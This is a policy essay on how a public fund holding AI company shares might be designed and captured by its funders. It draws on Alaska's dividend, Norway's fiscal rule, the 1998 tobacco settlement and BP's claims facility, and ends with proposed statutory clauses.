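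Altman co-founded a private version of such a system, World (originally Worldcoin), which gives its own cryptocurrency to people who let a device scan their irises. At its launch in July 2023, he and his co-founder described it as a possible path to an AI-funded basic income. Kenya suspended the project within days over worries about what would happen to the data. People who accepted the tokens also took on the risk that the price would fall, which it later did.

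### Payment in computing power

In a May 2024 interview on the *All-In* podcast, Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace the idea of a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of a future model's computing capacity, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. A year later, on Theo Von's podcast, he described a version measured in tokens, which he offered as a crazy idea rather than a plan. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies usually charge by the token. If the world could produce 20 quintillion tokens a year, he suggested, it might divide 8 quintillion equally, which would give every person about a billion.

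*The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed a more conventional scheme, which would have given everyone in the country the paid version of ChatGPT at a cost of up to £2 billion. Kyle reportedly never took it very seriously. The plan would have used public money to pay the company for the public's subscriptions.

A reasonable argument for paying people in computing power is that it could become very scarce if AI comes to do most valuable work, and a sum of money fixed today might then buy little of it. But a fund that owned shares in the companies selling computing power would also gain from the scarcity, and could still pay people in money.

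The arguments against paying people in AI services are stronger. Suppose a law required a company to provide $100 worth of benefits per person, and the company offered five months of a $20-a-month subscription that cost it $7 a month to supply. It would meet a $100 obligation for $35 and gain customers who had learned to use its product instead of a rival's. Because the price of a token tends to fall as models improve, a promise of a fixed number of tokens would also cost the company less every year. Letting people resell their credits would help, but then the company might as well sell the capacity itself and hand over the cash.

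Not every AI executive favors payment in kind. The U.S. Senate summary of S. 4825 quotes Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, calling for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks, though he didn't offer to fund them. Musk is right to prefer money, and a law on an AI fund should require every payout to be in dollars.

### Alaska's first formula and the 1999 vote

After the Supreme Court ruled against the 1980 law, Alaska adopted a dividend formula. Under the formula, the state takes 21 percent of the fund's total net income over the last five years, which is slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. A fund that earned $1 billion a year for five years would pay out $525 million. The state followed the formula for more than 30 years, so politicians had little say over the size of the check.

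They first asked voters to change this in September 1999. Oil prices had hit record lows the winter before, and the state faced a $1 billion gap in a $2.3 billion budget. The Democratic governor and most of the Republican legislature wanted to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Their plan ruled out a personal income tax. Residents would still have received $1,700 in both 1999 and 2000 (Oil & Gas Journal's *Alaskan issues*), more than the $1,540.88 paid in 1998, but later dividends would have been smaller. The Alaska Legislature's ballot question asked about using a portion of the earnings "after paying annual dividends to residents" and protecting the fund against inflation.

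Supporters of the plan to tap Alaska's trust fund spent $552,000, a third of it from major oil companies (Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*). Tourism companies, local governments, school boards and business groups also backed the plan, and many of them feared new taxes on industry if it failed. The opponents were a coalition of conservatives who wanted budget cuts, environmentalists who wanted higher oil taxes, and advocates for the poor. In the newsletter *off the record*, state senator Elton (1999) listed groups with names like Save Your Dividend and expected them to scramble for small donations.

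Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures* records 153,996 votes against and 30,994 in favor in the advisory vote, so supporters spent about $18 for each vote they won. An early poll had found 66 percent against, and the campaign seems to have changed few minds.

The oil companies' third of the money came to about $184,000, a trivial amount for them. They spent far more when voters were deciding on oil companies' taxes. In 2020, opponents of a proposed rise in Alaska's oil production tax raised $20.94 million, against $1.66 million for its supporters (Ballotpedia's *Alaska North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)*). ExxonMobil alone gave $5.82 million, about 20 times what all the major oil companies gave in 1999, adjusted for inflation. Voters rejected the tax. The comparison is rough because the campaigns were 21 years apart and only the 2020 vote was binding. Still, people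 drafting a law for an AI fund should probably worry more about companies influencing the tax that pays for the fund than about companies campaigning over the size of the check.

### The veto, the ruling and the 2018 law

In 2016 Alaska was short of oil money again. Legislators approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker cut the amount to $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. The state supreme court upheld the cut in its 2017 ruling on the fund's earnings, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017).

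Legislators had voted on the money every year since 1982, apparently because they suspected that an automatic payment would be unconstitutional. The ruling confirmed this. The 1982 formula was still law, but the state did not have to follow it.

The percent-of-market-value draw of 2018 then separated the fund's yearly payout from any formula for dividends. It started at 5.25 percent (Justia, *2018 Alaska Statutes*, 2018) and later fell to 5 percent. Since the 2019 fiscal year the money has gone into the state's general fund instead of a separate dividend fund, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2023). Legislators decide how much of it to pay as dividends.

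Alaska's legislators never repealed the old formula. FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income* shows both rules in the same section of the law. Alaskans therefore argue every year over a dividend that is set in law but not funded in the budget. In 2026 this "statutory" dividend was about $3,800. Paying it would have cost nearly $2.5 billion, more than 60 percent of the year's $4.0 billion draw, as listed in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

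Governor Dunleavy asked for the full dividend, in a budget that relied on $1.8 billion from the state's savings. The House instead voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend, at a cost of $992 million, and an extra $158 million for schools, some of which faced closure (Smith (2026), in *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). Representative Sarah Vance, who wanted the full dividend, said cutting it took $42.5 million out of her district's economy. The final dividend was $1,000 plus the energy payment. The 2025 dividend, also $1,000, was the smallest ever after inflation, according to Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*.

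### Whether the dividend made Alaskans defend the fund

Supporters of dividends argue that a yearly check gives people a reason to protect the fund from politicians. Their best evidence is Alaska's 1999 vote, when almost the whole political establishment wanted to spend the fund's earnings and voters rejected the idea by five to one. The state didn't regularly spend the earnings on services for almost two decades afterward, though a recovery in oil prices also made it much easier not to.

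But the voters were defending their checks, not necessarily the fund. The Alaska Democrats suggested in a September 1999 newsletter that many "no" voters objected only to a plan that relied entirely on lower dividends. The dividend has also done little to protect the principal, because people notice a smaller check but hardly anyone notices when the fund falls behind inflation. In the 2026 fiscal year, legislators skipped the transfer that protects the principal against inflation, which the corporation estimated at $1.5 billion. That is more than $2,200 per dividend recipient, about twice the dividend.

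Since 2016, paying dividends hasn't even protected the dividends themselves very well. Walker's veto stood, the 2018 law passed, and legislators have usually ignored the dividend formula since. Voters did react, and Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 by promising full dividends and back payments for the cuts. But he could not deliver them without cutting other spending. In June 2019 he vetoed about $444 million, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. The university prepared for mass layoffs, opponents began a campaign to recall him, and he restored much of the money that August. That year's dividend was $1,606, less than the full amount he had promised.

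Alaska provides the strongest evidence that dividends can crowd out services. The two dividends that the state House considered in 2026 differed by about $1.5 billion, nearly ten times the extra money it gave to schools. In recent years, though, services have mostly crowded out the dividend. Neither outcome shows that Alaska would have had better schools without a dividend. Legislators might have cut taxes on oil instead, or spent the money badly.

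When other state spending crowds out Alaska's dividend, everyone loses the same amount, so poor families lose the largest share of their income. Keithley (2026) notes in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that the richest fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in investment and property income in 2024, against about $1,300 for the middle fifth. The dividend is the only investment income many Alaskans get. An income tax would spread the cost differently, but the state abolished its income tax in 1980, two years before it paid the first dividend.

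Checks to citizens can stop politicians from spending an AI fund's money while public finances are healthy, but they become a target for cuts when finances weaken. Congress would have to decide in advance how to divide the yearly payout between checks and services. If it left two inconsistent rules in force, as Alaska did, citizens and schools could fight over a fixed sum while nobody asked the AI companies for more.

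### Norway's spending rule

Norway's fund pays no dividend to citizens. Instead, a yearly transfer from the fund covers the gap between government spending and non-oil revenue. The fiscal guideline limits that gap, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government estimated this return at 4 percent of the fund's value when it introduced the guideline in 2001, and lowered the estimate to 3 percent with the 2018 budget.

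The limit applies to a "structural" deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms, recessions and some one-time items. The government can therefore spend more in a recession, when tax revenue falls, without breaking the rule. For 2026 it proposed a structural deficit of 579.4 billion kroner but expected the actual transfer to be lower, at 452.2 billion, mainly because a change in tax collection would bring in extra revenue that year (Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*). The finance ministry estimates that spending 2.7 percent of the fund in normal times leads to average spending of 3 percent, because governments spend more in bad times.

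The ministry also spreads out the effect of market swings. In 2025 the fund's value dropped from above 20,000 billion kroner in February to just below 18,000 billion in April. A strict limit of 3 percent of the current value would have fallen by about 60 billion kroner in those two months. Under the guideline, governments should instead adjust spending over several years, so that a fall in share prices doesn't force sudden cuts to services such as hospitals. This gives ministers more discretion than a formula would, but they have recently stayed within the limit. The proposed budget for 2027 would use 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 percent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026)).

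That is more than $10,000 for every person in Norway, around ten times Alaska's latest dividend, but no one gets a check. The money goes into ordinary spending on pensions, hospitals and schools. An oil company therefore has no list of recipients to influence, no payment date to choose and no app to offer. It can still lobby over the budget, like any other company.

### How quickly payouts should follow the market

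AI shares could easily lose half their value, and the payout rule determines how soon citizens' payments would fall. If a fund were worth 100 for four years and then 50, a 5 percent draw on its current value would drop from 5 to 2.5. A 5 percent draw on its five-year average value, which would be 90, would pay 4.5.

Alaska's rule delays the fall further because it uses the first five of the last six fiscal years, leaving out the year that has just ended. If the fund was also worth 100 in the year before the four good ones, the payout would still be 5 after the crash. The table shows payouts under the three rules if the fund then stays at 50.

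| Years since the fall | 5% of current value | 5% of five-year average | Alaska's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The delay gives families and budget writers several years to adjust, but it takes more money out of the fund in the meantime. Right after the fall, Alaska's rule takes 5 from a fund of 50, or 10 percent. In the table, the fund earns enough to stay at 50. If it earned nothing for five years, it would have about 30 left under Alaska's rule, 33 under the five-year average and 39 under a draw on current value. A fund concentrated in a few companies should therefore set a lower percentage if it uses a long average, because it may not recover from a fall.

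Gains affect payouts just as slowly. After the Alaska fund's record year in 2021, the legislature's finance director, Alexei Painter, explained that the results would take several years to reach the draw (Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record-breaking, but annual draws are average*). This delay would be an advantage for an AI fund, because a company would have little reason to time good news for the payout. Suppose a funding round or a much-hyped launch doubled the value of the fund from 100 to 200 just before the valuation date. A draw on current value would double the next payout from 5 to 10, while a five-year average would raise it to 6 and Alaska's rule would leave it at 5.

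The percentage paid out matters as much as the averaging. At Norway's 3 percent, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay about $620 a person instead of a little over $1,000. His larger figure also depends on companies that mostly don't make money yet. When reporters asked him what would happen if they never made a profit, he replied, "We will see what happens" (Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*).

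### Checks, accounts and the budget compared

The Trump administration has not settled on a form either. Munis relays a report that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to use AI companies' shares to fund Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Each form gives funders different opportunities for capture.

| What a funder might influence | Yearly check | Individual accounts | Budget funding |
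|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets paid | Very little, if everyone gets the same | A lot, if donors can pick groups of recipients | Only through ordinary lobbying |
| When they get paid | Nothing, if the law fixes the date | The date of each gift | Nothing |
| The payment system | A contract to run it, unless the law forbids this | Apps and other services for account holders | Nothing, since no one needs to register |
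| Payment in its own products | Possible, unless the law requires dollars | Difficult, because the accounts hold index funds | Possible, if agencies spend the money on its products |

Paying the money into the general budget leaves the least room for capture. In the United States, however, the yearly payout from OpenAI's 5 percent stake would be about $2.1 billion, and the federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so nobody could tell whether Congress had used the money for something new or borrowed a little less.

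Once money is in a child's individual account, no company can take it back or tell the child how to spend it at 18, and later Congresses would find it politically very hard to seize. Until then, donors have more freedom than under either alternative. Congress could fix this by putting the shares in a public fund first, then having the Treasury sell them and deposit an equal amount in every child's account. If $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares sold at full price, each of the 60 million accounts would get a one-time payment of about $710, and adults would get nothing.

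For a small fund, this is probably a better use of the money than a yearly check of about six dollars, which would hardly be worth the cost of sending. Checks start to make sense when a fund can pay several hundred dollars a year. At that size, the law should promise every eligible resident the same dollar amount and have a public agency pay it on a date that neither the companies nor the president can move. January would be a better month than October because it falls after the November elections and at least nine months before the next ones.

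## What the companies may say, and pay others to say, about the fund

Even if a public agency sends out every payment on a fixed date, someone else can take the credit. In April 2020 the US Treasury printed President Trump's name on millions of paper pandemic relief checks, though the money was public. A company that had given shares to the fund would have a better claim to people's thanks, and could remind them of it whenever Congress proposed to tax or regulate the industry.

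Funders can also influence what people hear about a fund by limiting what its staff may say, calling it independent, paying for research and spending on elections. A law can stop some of this, but in the United States the First Amendment protects companies' right to do much of the rest.

### Names and credit

Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) described OpenAI's donated shares as seed money for what the company "has branded" a Public Wealth Fund. That name is much less of a problem than "OpenAI Dividend" would be, because it leaves out the company, but it could suggest that the public owns more than it does.

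Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Senator Sanders at a private meeting in June 2026 that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies, but couldn't support 50 percent. Both men can now say they favor public ownership of AI. Voters who don't follow the news closely may not notice that Sanders wants the public to have a stake ten times as large as OpenAI has offered.

The findings of S. 4825, in the text from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, state that "industry leaders support the creation" of an AI fund. That helps Sanders show that the idea isn't extreme, but it would also put favorable publicity for the companies into federal law. Drafters should keep industry endorsements out of bills and put them in press releases instead.

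It is uncertain how much the companies would benefit from getting credit for the fund. In a June poll described in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026), 43 percent of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public. However, people may be less suspicious of a company that sends them money.

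### The tobacco companies' limits on an anti-smoking foundation

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits brought by 46 states and agreed, among other things, to pay for a new charity to discourage young people from smoking. The charity, then called the American Legacy Foundation, is now the Truth Initiative, according to U.S. Tobacco Atlas' *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*.

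The companies had no seats on the board. Associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two directors, and those six chose five experts in health or child psychology. But the companies had negotiated over what the foundation could say. The agreement (copy from the Idaho Attorney General, 2018) bars the foundation from lobbying or taking sides on candidates or ballot initiatives. Its main education fund could pay only for messages about tobacco's addictiveness, health effects and social costs, and not for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company, terms the agreement didn't define.

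The companies also limited how long they would pay. They owed the foundation $25 million a year for about a decade, plus $1.45 billion for the education fund between 1999 and 2003. From 2004 they owed another $300 million a year, but only if the companies in the settlement still held at least 99.05 percent of the US cigarette market. Cheap brands from companies outside the settlement soon took more than 1 percent of the market, and the large payments ended.

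The negotiators must have foreseen this, because the same agreement has a long formula for cutting the companies' payments to the states if outsiders took market share. The condition also gave an anti-smoking charity a financial interest in the biggest cigarette companies keeping nearly all their customers. An AI company might similarly offer to contribute only as long as American developers lead the world market. That would sound patriotic, but it would give the fund a reason to praise those developers and criticize their competitors.

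The cigarette makers accepted limits on their own speech too. They promised not to challenge the basic validity of most existing state tobacco control laws. The settlement's exhibits, published in the California Attorney General's *Exhibits A-U*, include a list headed "Potential legislation not to be opposed". The companies also had to post internal documents disclosed in the lawsuits on their websites, and to keep adding new ones until June 2010. This let journalists, researchers and the foundation read the evidence.

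### Lorillard's lawsuit

The foundation spent much of its money on a campaign called "truth", aimed at rebellious teenagers. Published research had found that exposing the industry's marketing tactics was the most effective way to put these teenagers off smoking, so the most effective message was also the most likely to break the agreement.

In one television ad, young people parked a wood chipper outside a tobacco company's headquarters and offered to shred its embarrassing documents. In another, they tried to deliver a lie detector because the company had said both that nicotine was addictive and that it wasn't. A radio ad played a recorded call to Lorillard, one of the four big cigarette makers, in which a dog walker offered to sell the company urine, since urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

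Lorillard argued that the ads vilified the industry. The dispute went to court in February 2002 and, together with funding cuts, held back the campaign, according to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*. A Delaware judge ruled for the foundation in 2005, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in July 2006. It defined vilification as denunciation that was both unfounded and either abusive or slanderous. Lorillard didn't dispute the facts in the ads, and the judges found the ads' tone friendly, if mocking.

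The foundation won on narrow grounds. The judges defined a personal attack partly as a verbal assault that is "fiercely or severely critical", and they relied on how politely the teenagers in the ads behaved. A sober, factual but very harsh report might therefore be riskier than a joke about dog urine. The judges also held that an ad could break the rule by attacking tobacco companies as a group, although the lower court had required it to identify a particular company.

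The court also held that Lorillard could sue. The foundation had never signed the settlement, but the states that created it had bound it to the terms. The foundation's website had also let visitors send ready-made insulting emails to tobacco employees. The lower court found these emails were personal attacks but gave Lorillard no remedy, because the foundation had removed the feature and the company had spent less than $1,000 blocking the messages. An AI fund that accepted a clause like this one could spend years in court over its own annual report, even if it won.

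### What the "truth" campaign achieved

The best-known estimate of the campaign's effect comes from Matthew Farrelly and colleagues, who compared areas where teenagers had seen more or fewer of the ads. Between 1999 and 2002, the proportion of students in grades 8, 10 and 12 who smoked fell from 25.3 to 18 percent. The researchers attributed about 22 percent of that fall, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, to the campaign. Cigarettes also became much more expensive in those years, which the researchers tried to account for.

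The foundation's president was one of the study's authors, so readers should treat the study with some of the caution they would apply to a tobacco company's research. Its comparison between areas is still reasonably good evidence, because the campaign reached some areas more than others.

Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign at the same time, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." Farrelly's group found that teenagers who had seen those ads were more open to smoking. Melanie Wakefield and colleagues, who did not work for the foundation, reported in 2006 that tobacco companies' ads for young people had no clear benefit, and that older teenagers who had seen more of the companies' ads for parents had stronger intentions to smoke. Cigarette companies paid for all of these campaigns, but the one they did not control seems to have worked much better.

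### What BP's claims administrator could call himself

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, federal law required BP to set up a process for paying people who had lost income because of the spill. In June the White House announced a $20 billion fund and an "Independent Claims Facility". Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who had run the September 11 victims' compensation fund, took charge of the facility.

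Lawyers suing BP complained that the word "independent" was misleading. Judge Carl Barbier largely agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re* (2011), an order dated February 2 of that year. He accepted that BP did not control Feinberg's decisions on individual claims, apart from a press report that it had ordered payment of one $10 million claim. But many other facts tied Feinberg to the company:

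- BP had chosen him, with White House approval but without consulting the claimants.
- It paid his firm a flat fee, which Courthouse News put at $850,000, each month.
- It had agreed to cover the firm's legal liabilities.
- It received the information that claimants submitted and could use it as it liked.
- It could appeal against awards over $500,000.

The judge intervened because claimants had to sign away their right to sue BP, and everyone else who might be liable, before they could receive a final payment. Feinberg had publicly told them they didn't need a lawyer and would do much better taking his offer than going to court. People might reasonably follow that advice from a neutral official, but not from somebody working for the company they could sue.

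Judge Barbier ordered Feinberg and his staff to stop calling themselves "neutral" or completely "independent" of BP, and to disclose that they were acting on its behalf. They also had to tell claimants that they had a right to a lawyer, and that BP was paying the supposedly free lawyers who helped with their claims. BP had argued that this violated the First Amendment, but Barbier answered that courts may correct misleading communications with people who have a stake in a pending class action, as long as the restrictions are narrow. He rejected some of the restrictions that the claimants' lawyers wanted. BP said the facility would immediately adopt any of the measures it wasn't already following, according to Claims Journal's *Oil Spill Claims Administrator Feinberg Not Independnent of BP* (2011).

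Drafters can use the order to test an AI fund's claims of independence by asking who chooses, pays, insures and can dismiss the people in charge, and who sees their data. They can't assume that the government will object to a misleading label, because the White House itself had announced the facility as "independent".

### OpenAI's policy grants

OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 and model credits for work on its own policy ideas. It also planned discussions at a new OpenAI Workshop in Washington, due to open in May 2026. OpenAI says the purpose is to keep up momentum in a conversation that the country needs, and it invites people to challenge its ideas or choose among them through the democratic process.

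The invitation to disagree may be sincere, but the company still chooses the questions and the researchers. A scholar who thinks Congress should simply tax AI companies could apply, but would have to present the work as a response to OpenAI's agenda. The credits are a smaller problem, since they cost OpenAI less than their face value and get researchers used to its products.

The tobacco industry's record gives good reason to worry. In 1998 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The industry may have chosen researchers who already agreed with it instead of changing anyone's mind, but either way the public read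 a skewed set of conclusions. The 1998 settlement made the cigarette companies close the research council through which they had funded scientists for decades.

OpenAI's grants are far smaller and more open than the tobacco industry's program was. The best protection is for recipients to publish their contracts, including any right OpenAI has to see results early. The company could also let an outside panel choose the recipients, as Britain now does for gambling research after the controversy over GambleAware.

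### Election spending

AI companies and their investors have put much more money into elections than into policy research. By early 2026 three sources had announced about $210 million between them:

| Source | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whose donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $125 million raised in 2025 | Candidates who favor light, national AI rules |
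| Meta | About $65 million to its own committees | Mostly state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action | Candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards |

These are the groups' own figures from before most of the campaign, and the Federal Election Commission's records will have fuller totals. Even so, $210 million is about a tenth of what a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would pay the whole country in a year.

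The groups are campaigning over AI regulation, not over who should own the companies. But the legislators who regulate AI would also set the tax rate for a fund, approve its trustees and decide whether to accept a company's gift. AI companies have paid for both sides of the regulation debate, which helps a little because the money doesn't all support one view.

The public can trace only some of this spending. Leading the Future must name its donors because it is a super PAC, but Public First Action is a nonprofit and generally doesn't have to. Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, but another company could have given the same amount without disclosing it.

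### What the polls measure

Supporters of public ownership often cite Verasight's June poll of 1,690 adults, in which 69 percent favored a law that would make AI companies hand over half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Among people randomly given a version that named Senator Sanders as the sponsor, support fell to 64 percent overall, and from 59 to 48 percent among Republicans. Strong support rose by 3 points, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, which printed the full question.

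The poll question describes the bill accurately but doesn't mention the parts most likely to lose support, which are that existing shareholders would get nothing for their shares and that federal officials would vote the stock and join company boards. "Owned by the American public" also sounds better than "owned by the government". Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, listed such wording effects among the reasons to be cautious about the result.

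Two earlier polls show how much the wording matters. In August 2025, just after the Intel deal, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that 56 percent of voters disapproved of the federal government taking a significant stake in a private company. The same week, a pollster cited by The Washington Times (2025) claimed clear bipartisan support for the Intel deal itself, based on an online sample of 600. People may well dislike government ownership in general but like a particular deal that politicians present as a way to compete with China.

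Support also looks weaker when people have alternatives. In a July survey, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could pick any of seven things to ask of policymakers. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend, but only 39.9 percent picked it. Just 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, used a better method in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). It tested 79 policies, including a sovereign wealth fund, and showed people arguments for and against each one.

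The safest conclusion is that Americans want AI companies to pay something, and that they trust the government to supervise those companies more than they trust the companies to supervise themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same preference for government authority among Americans in a seven-country survey experiment. None of this shows that voters want officials to run AI companies. A funder could easily commission a poll showing a majority for its own plan, so the public should see the exact questions in any poll a funder pays for.

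### Clauses, and what the First Amendment allows

A law on an AI fund could include these five clauses:

- Name: "No contributor's name, trademark or product, and no living person's name, may appear in the name of the Fund or of any payment from it."
- Criticism: "Any agreement that limits what the Fund, its staff or its grantees may publish about a contributor is void. A contributor may sue over such a publication only on grounds open to any member of the public."
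- Independence: "In communications with recipients, neither the Fund nor a contributor may call any person independent of a company that selects, pays, insures or can dismiss that person."
- Research: "Each year the Fund shall give 0.1 percent of its payout to the National Science Foundation for research on the Fund. Contributors may not choose topics or recipients, or see results before publication."
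- Disclosure: "Every three months each contributor shall publish what it has spent on lobbying, advertising, research, polling and elections in connection with the Fund or the taxes that finance it. It shall name the recipients and print all poll questions in full."

The first clause is legally sound because the government can choose the names of its own programs. Congress can also stop companies from misusing the name. It already forbids misleading uses of the words "Social Security", and in 2005 a federal appeals court upheld a penalty of more than $500,000 against a group for sending mail that resembled official letters. But Congress could not stop OpenAI from truthfully advertising that it had given 5 percent of its shares to the public.

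The clause on criticism restricts contracts, so it should survive a First Amendment challenge, but it doesn't protect the fund from politicians. Courts treat what a public body publishes as the government's own speech, and in 2006 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. A president could therefore order the fund's staff to stop criticizing a friendly company. The law should require the fund to publish specific things, such as its contracts, its votes and its evaluations of contributors, so that such an order would be illegal.

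Congress would need the independence clause because a court might not be able to act as Barbier did. His authority came from a pending class action, and dividend recipients are not usually suing anyone. The clause covers only misleading statements to recipients, which makes it easier to defend than a general ban on the word "independent".

Under the research clause, companies can still pay for their own studies, and a law forbidding this would probably be unconstitutional. The clause would give researchers another source of money. If the fund held 5 percent of OpenAI and paid out $2.1 billion a year, 0.1 percent of that would cover 21 grants of the maximum size OpenAI offers. The fund could also refuse to hire evaluators who had recently taken a contributor's money.

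Disclosure rules have the best record in court. The Supreme Court upheld them for lobbying in 1954 and for election spending in 2010. Federal law already makes companies report every quarter what they spend on lobbying officials, but not what they spend on advertising to the public or on research grants. Congress should limit the new disclosure rule to the contributors' own spending, because in 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names.

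Congress can't bar a contributor from praising or attacking the fund, or from spending its own money independently on elections. Since 1978 the Supreme Court has also protected companies' spending on ballot measures, so a state couldn't ban a campaign like the one oil companies helped pay for in Alaska in 1999.

A contract can restrict a company's speech more than a law can, as when the cigarette makers agreed not to oppose certain legislation. A government could ask an AI company for a similar promise in return for accepting its shares. But if officials who regulate the company asked for this promise, they would probably be sued for coercion. The promise would also stop the company from speaking up when it was right, for instance about a badly drafted tax.

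## How public income from AI companies can weaken their regulation

A company can benefit from the public's dependence on the fund without ever mentioning its contribution. When citizens receive money that rises and falls with the company's value, they have a reason to oppose measures that would lower it, such as a safety test that delays a new model or an antitrust case that could break the company up. They can estimate what a measure would cost them, but its benefit may be a prevented accident, which nobody will notice. Officials who expect complaints then soften the measure, postpone it or never propose it.

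Every government that taxes companies has some incentive to regulate them lightly. Owning shares strengthens that incentive, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect for decades to come. A rule that slowly reduces a company's profits lowers its tax payments gradually, but it lowers the value of the government's shares on the day of the announcement. Microsoft's shares fell by about 14 percent on April 3, 2000, after settlement talks in the US government's antitrust case against the company had collapsed.

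Researchers can't easily study rules that nobody proposed. The best evidence comes from officials who openly defended a company whose money they needed.

### The attorneys general and Philip Morris's bond

In March 2003 Nicholas Byron, a state judge in Madison County, Illinois, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers into thinking light cigarettes were safer. To appeal, a company in Illinois normally had to post a bond covering the whole judgment plus costs and interest, so the winners could collect if the appeal failed. Byron set the bond at $12 billion.

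Philip Morris also owed the states about $2.5 billion on April 15, its yearly payment under the 1998 settlement that created the anti-smoking foundation. It told the attorneys general that it was "presently uncertain" whether it would pay, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. *Once Foes of Big Tobacco, States Have Been Hooked* (Fairclough and O'Connell, 2003) reported that the company usually paid by March 31 but did not that year. Virginia had to put off a $767 million bond sale that relied on the settlement money.

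Christine Gregoire, Washington's attorney general, sued the cigarette companies in 1996. In April 2003, she and 36 other attorneys general asked Byron to lower Philip Morris's appeal bond enough to protect its payments to the states. They wrote that they were acting for "innocent third parties" who relied on state programs, not for Philip Morris. They took no position on the verdict and threatened to sue the company if it missed the payment (California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*).

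Their argument had some merit. A very large bond can stop a company from appealing, and a bankrupt Philip Morris might not have paid the smokers either. But the company may have exaggerated its difficulties. Matthew Myers, who ran the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, pointed out that its parent, Altria, had an $8 billion credit line and paid about $5 billion a year in dividends. Altria replied that Philip Morris couldn't post the bond, but did not say whether Altria itself could.

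The day before the payment was due, Byron cut the bond to a $6 billion note and $800 million in cash, which the company could pay in quarterly installments. An appeals court ruled that he lacked the authority to cut it, but the Illinois Supreme Court restored the reduced bond that September (Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*). In 2005 the same court overturned the verdict for reasons unrelated to the bond, and the smokers received nothing.

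Lawmakers had already gone further than the attorneys general. By April 2003, 16 states had capped appeal bonds, and in four of them the cap protected only cigarette companies that had joined the settlement. California's legislators set their cap at $150 million and wrote into the law that its purpose was to "secure and protect" the settlement money (CDTFA's *Section 104558* (2024), from the state tax agency's guide to its laws). That is unusually direct evidence of dependence. The Illinois Senate, by contrast, rejected a proposal to cut Philip Morris's bond to just over $1 billion (California Healthline's *Illinois Senate Rejects Proposal To Cap Philip Morris' Appeals Bond Payment*).

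The settlement's formula strengthened the states' financial interest in the companies. If the big manufacturers ship 10 percent fewer cigarettes, their payments fall by 9.8 percent before an adjustment for inflation. If they lose market share to companies outside the settlement, the payments can fall much further, and a single state can lose its entire payment for the year, according to *Sin Taxes* (Haile, 2011). By 2003, 22 states had passed laws that made it harder for small discount brands to undercut the large ones. Those laws also had a legitimate purpose, since the makers of the small brands weren't paying for the same diseases their cigarettes caused.

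### What the settlement money did to tobacco policy

States kept regulating tobacco after the settlement. In March 2003, while New York was hoping to sell bonds backed by its settlement payments, it passed one of the country's toughest laws against smoking in public places. In *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, Sloan and Trogdon found that state cigarette taxes were about 10 cents a pack higher after the settlement, allowing for other influences. Taxes on beer, whose makers had faced no such lawsuits, did not rise in the same way.

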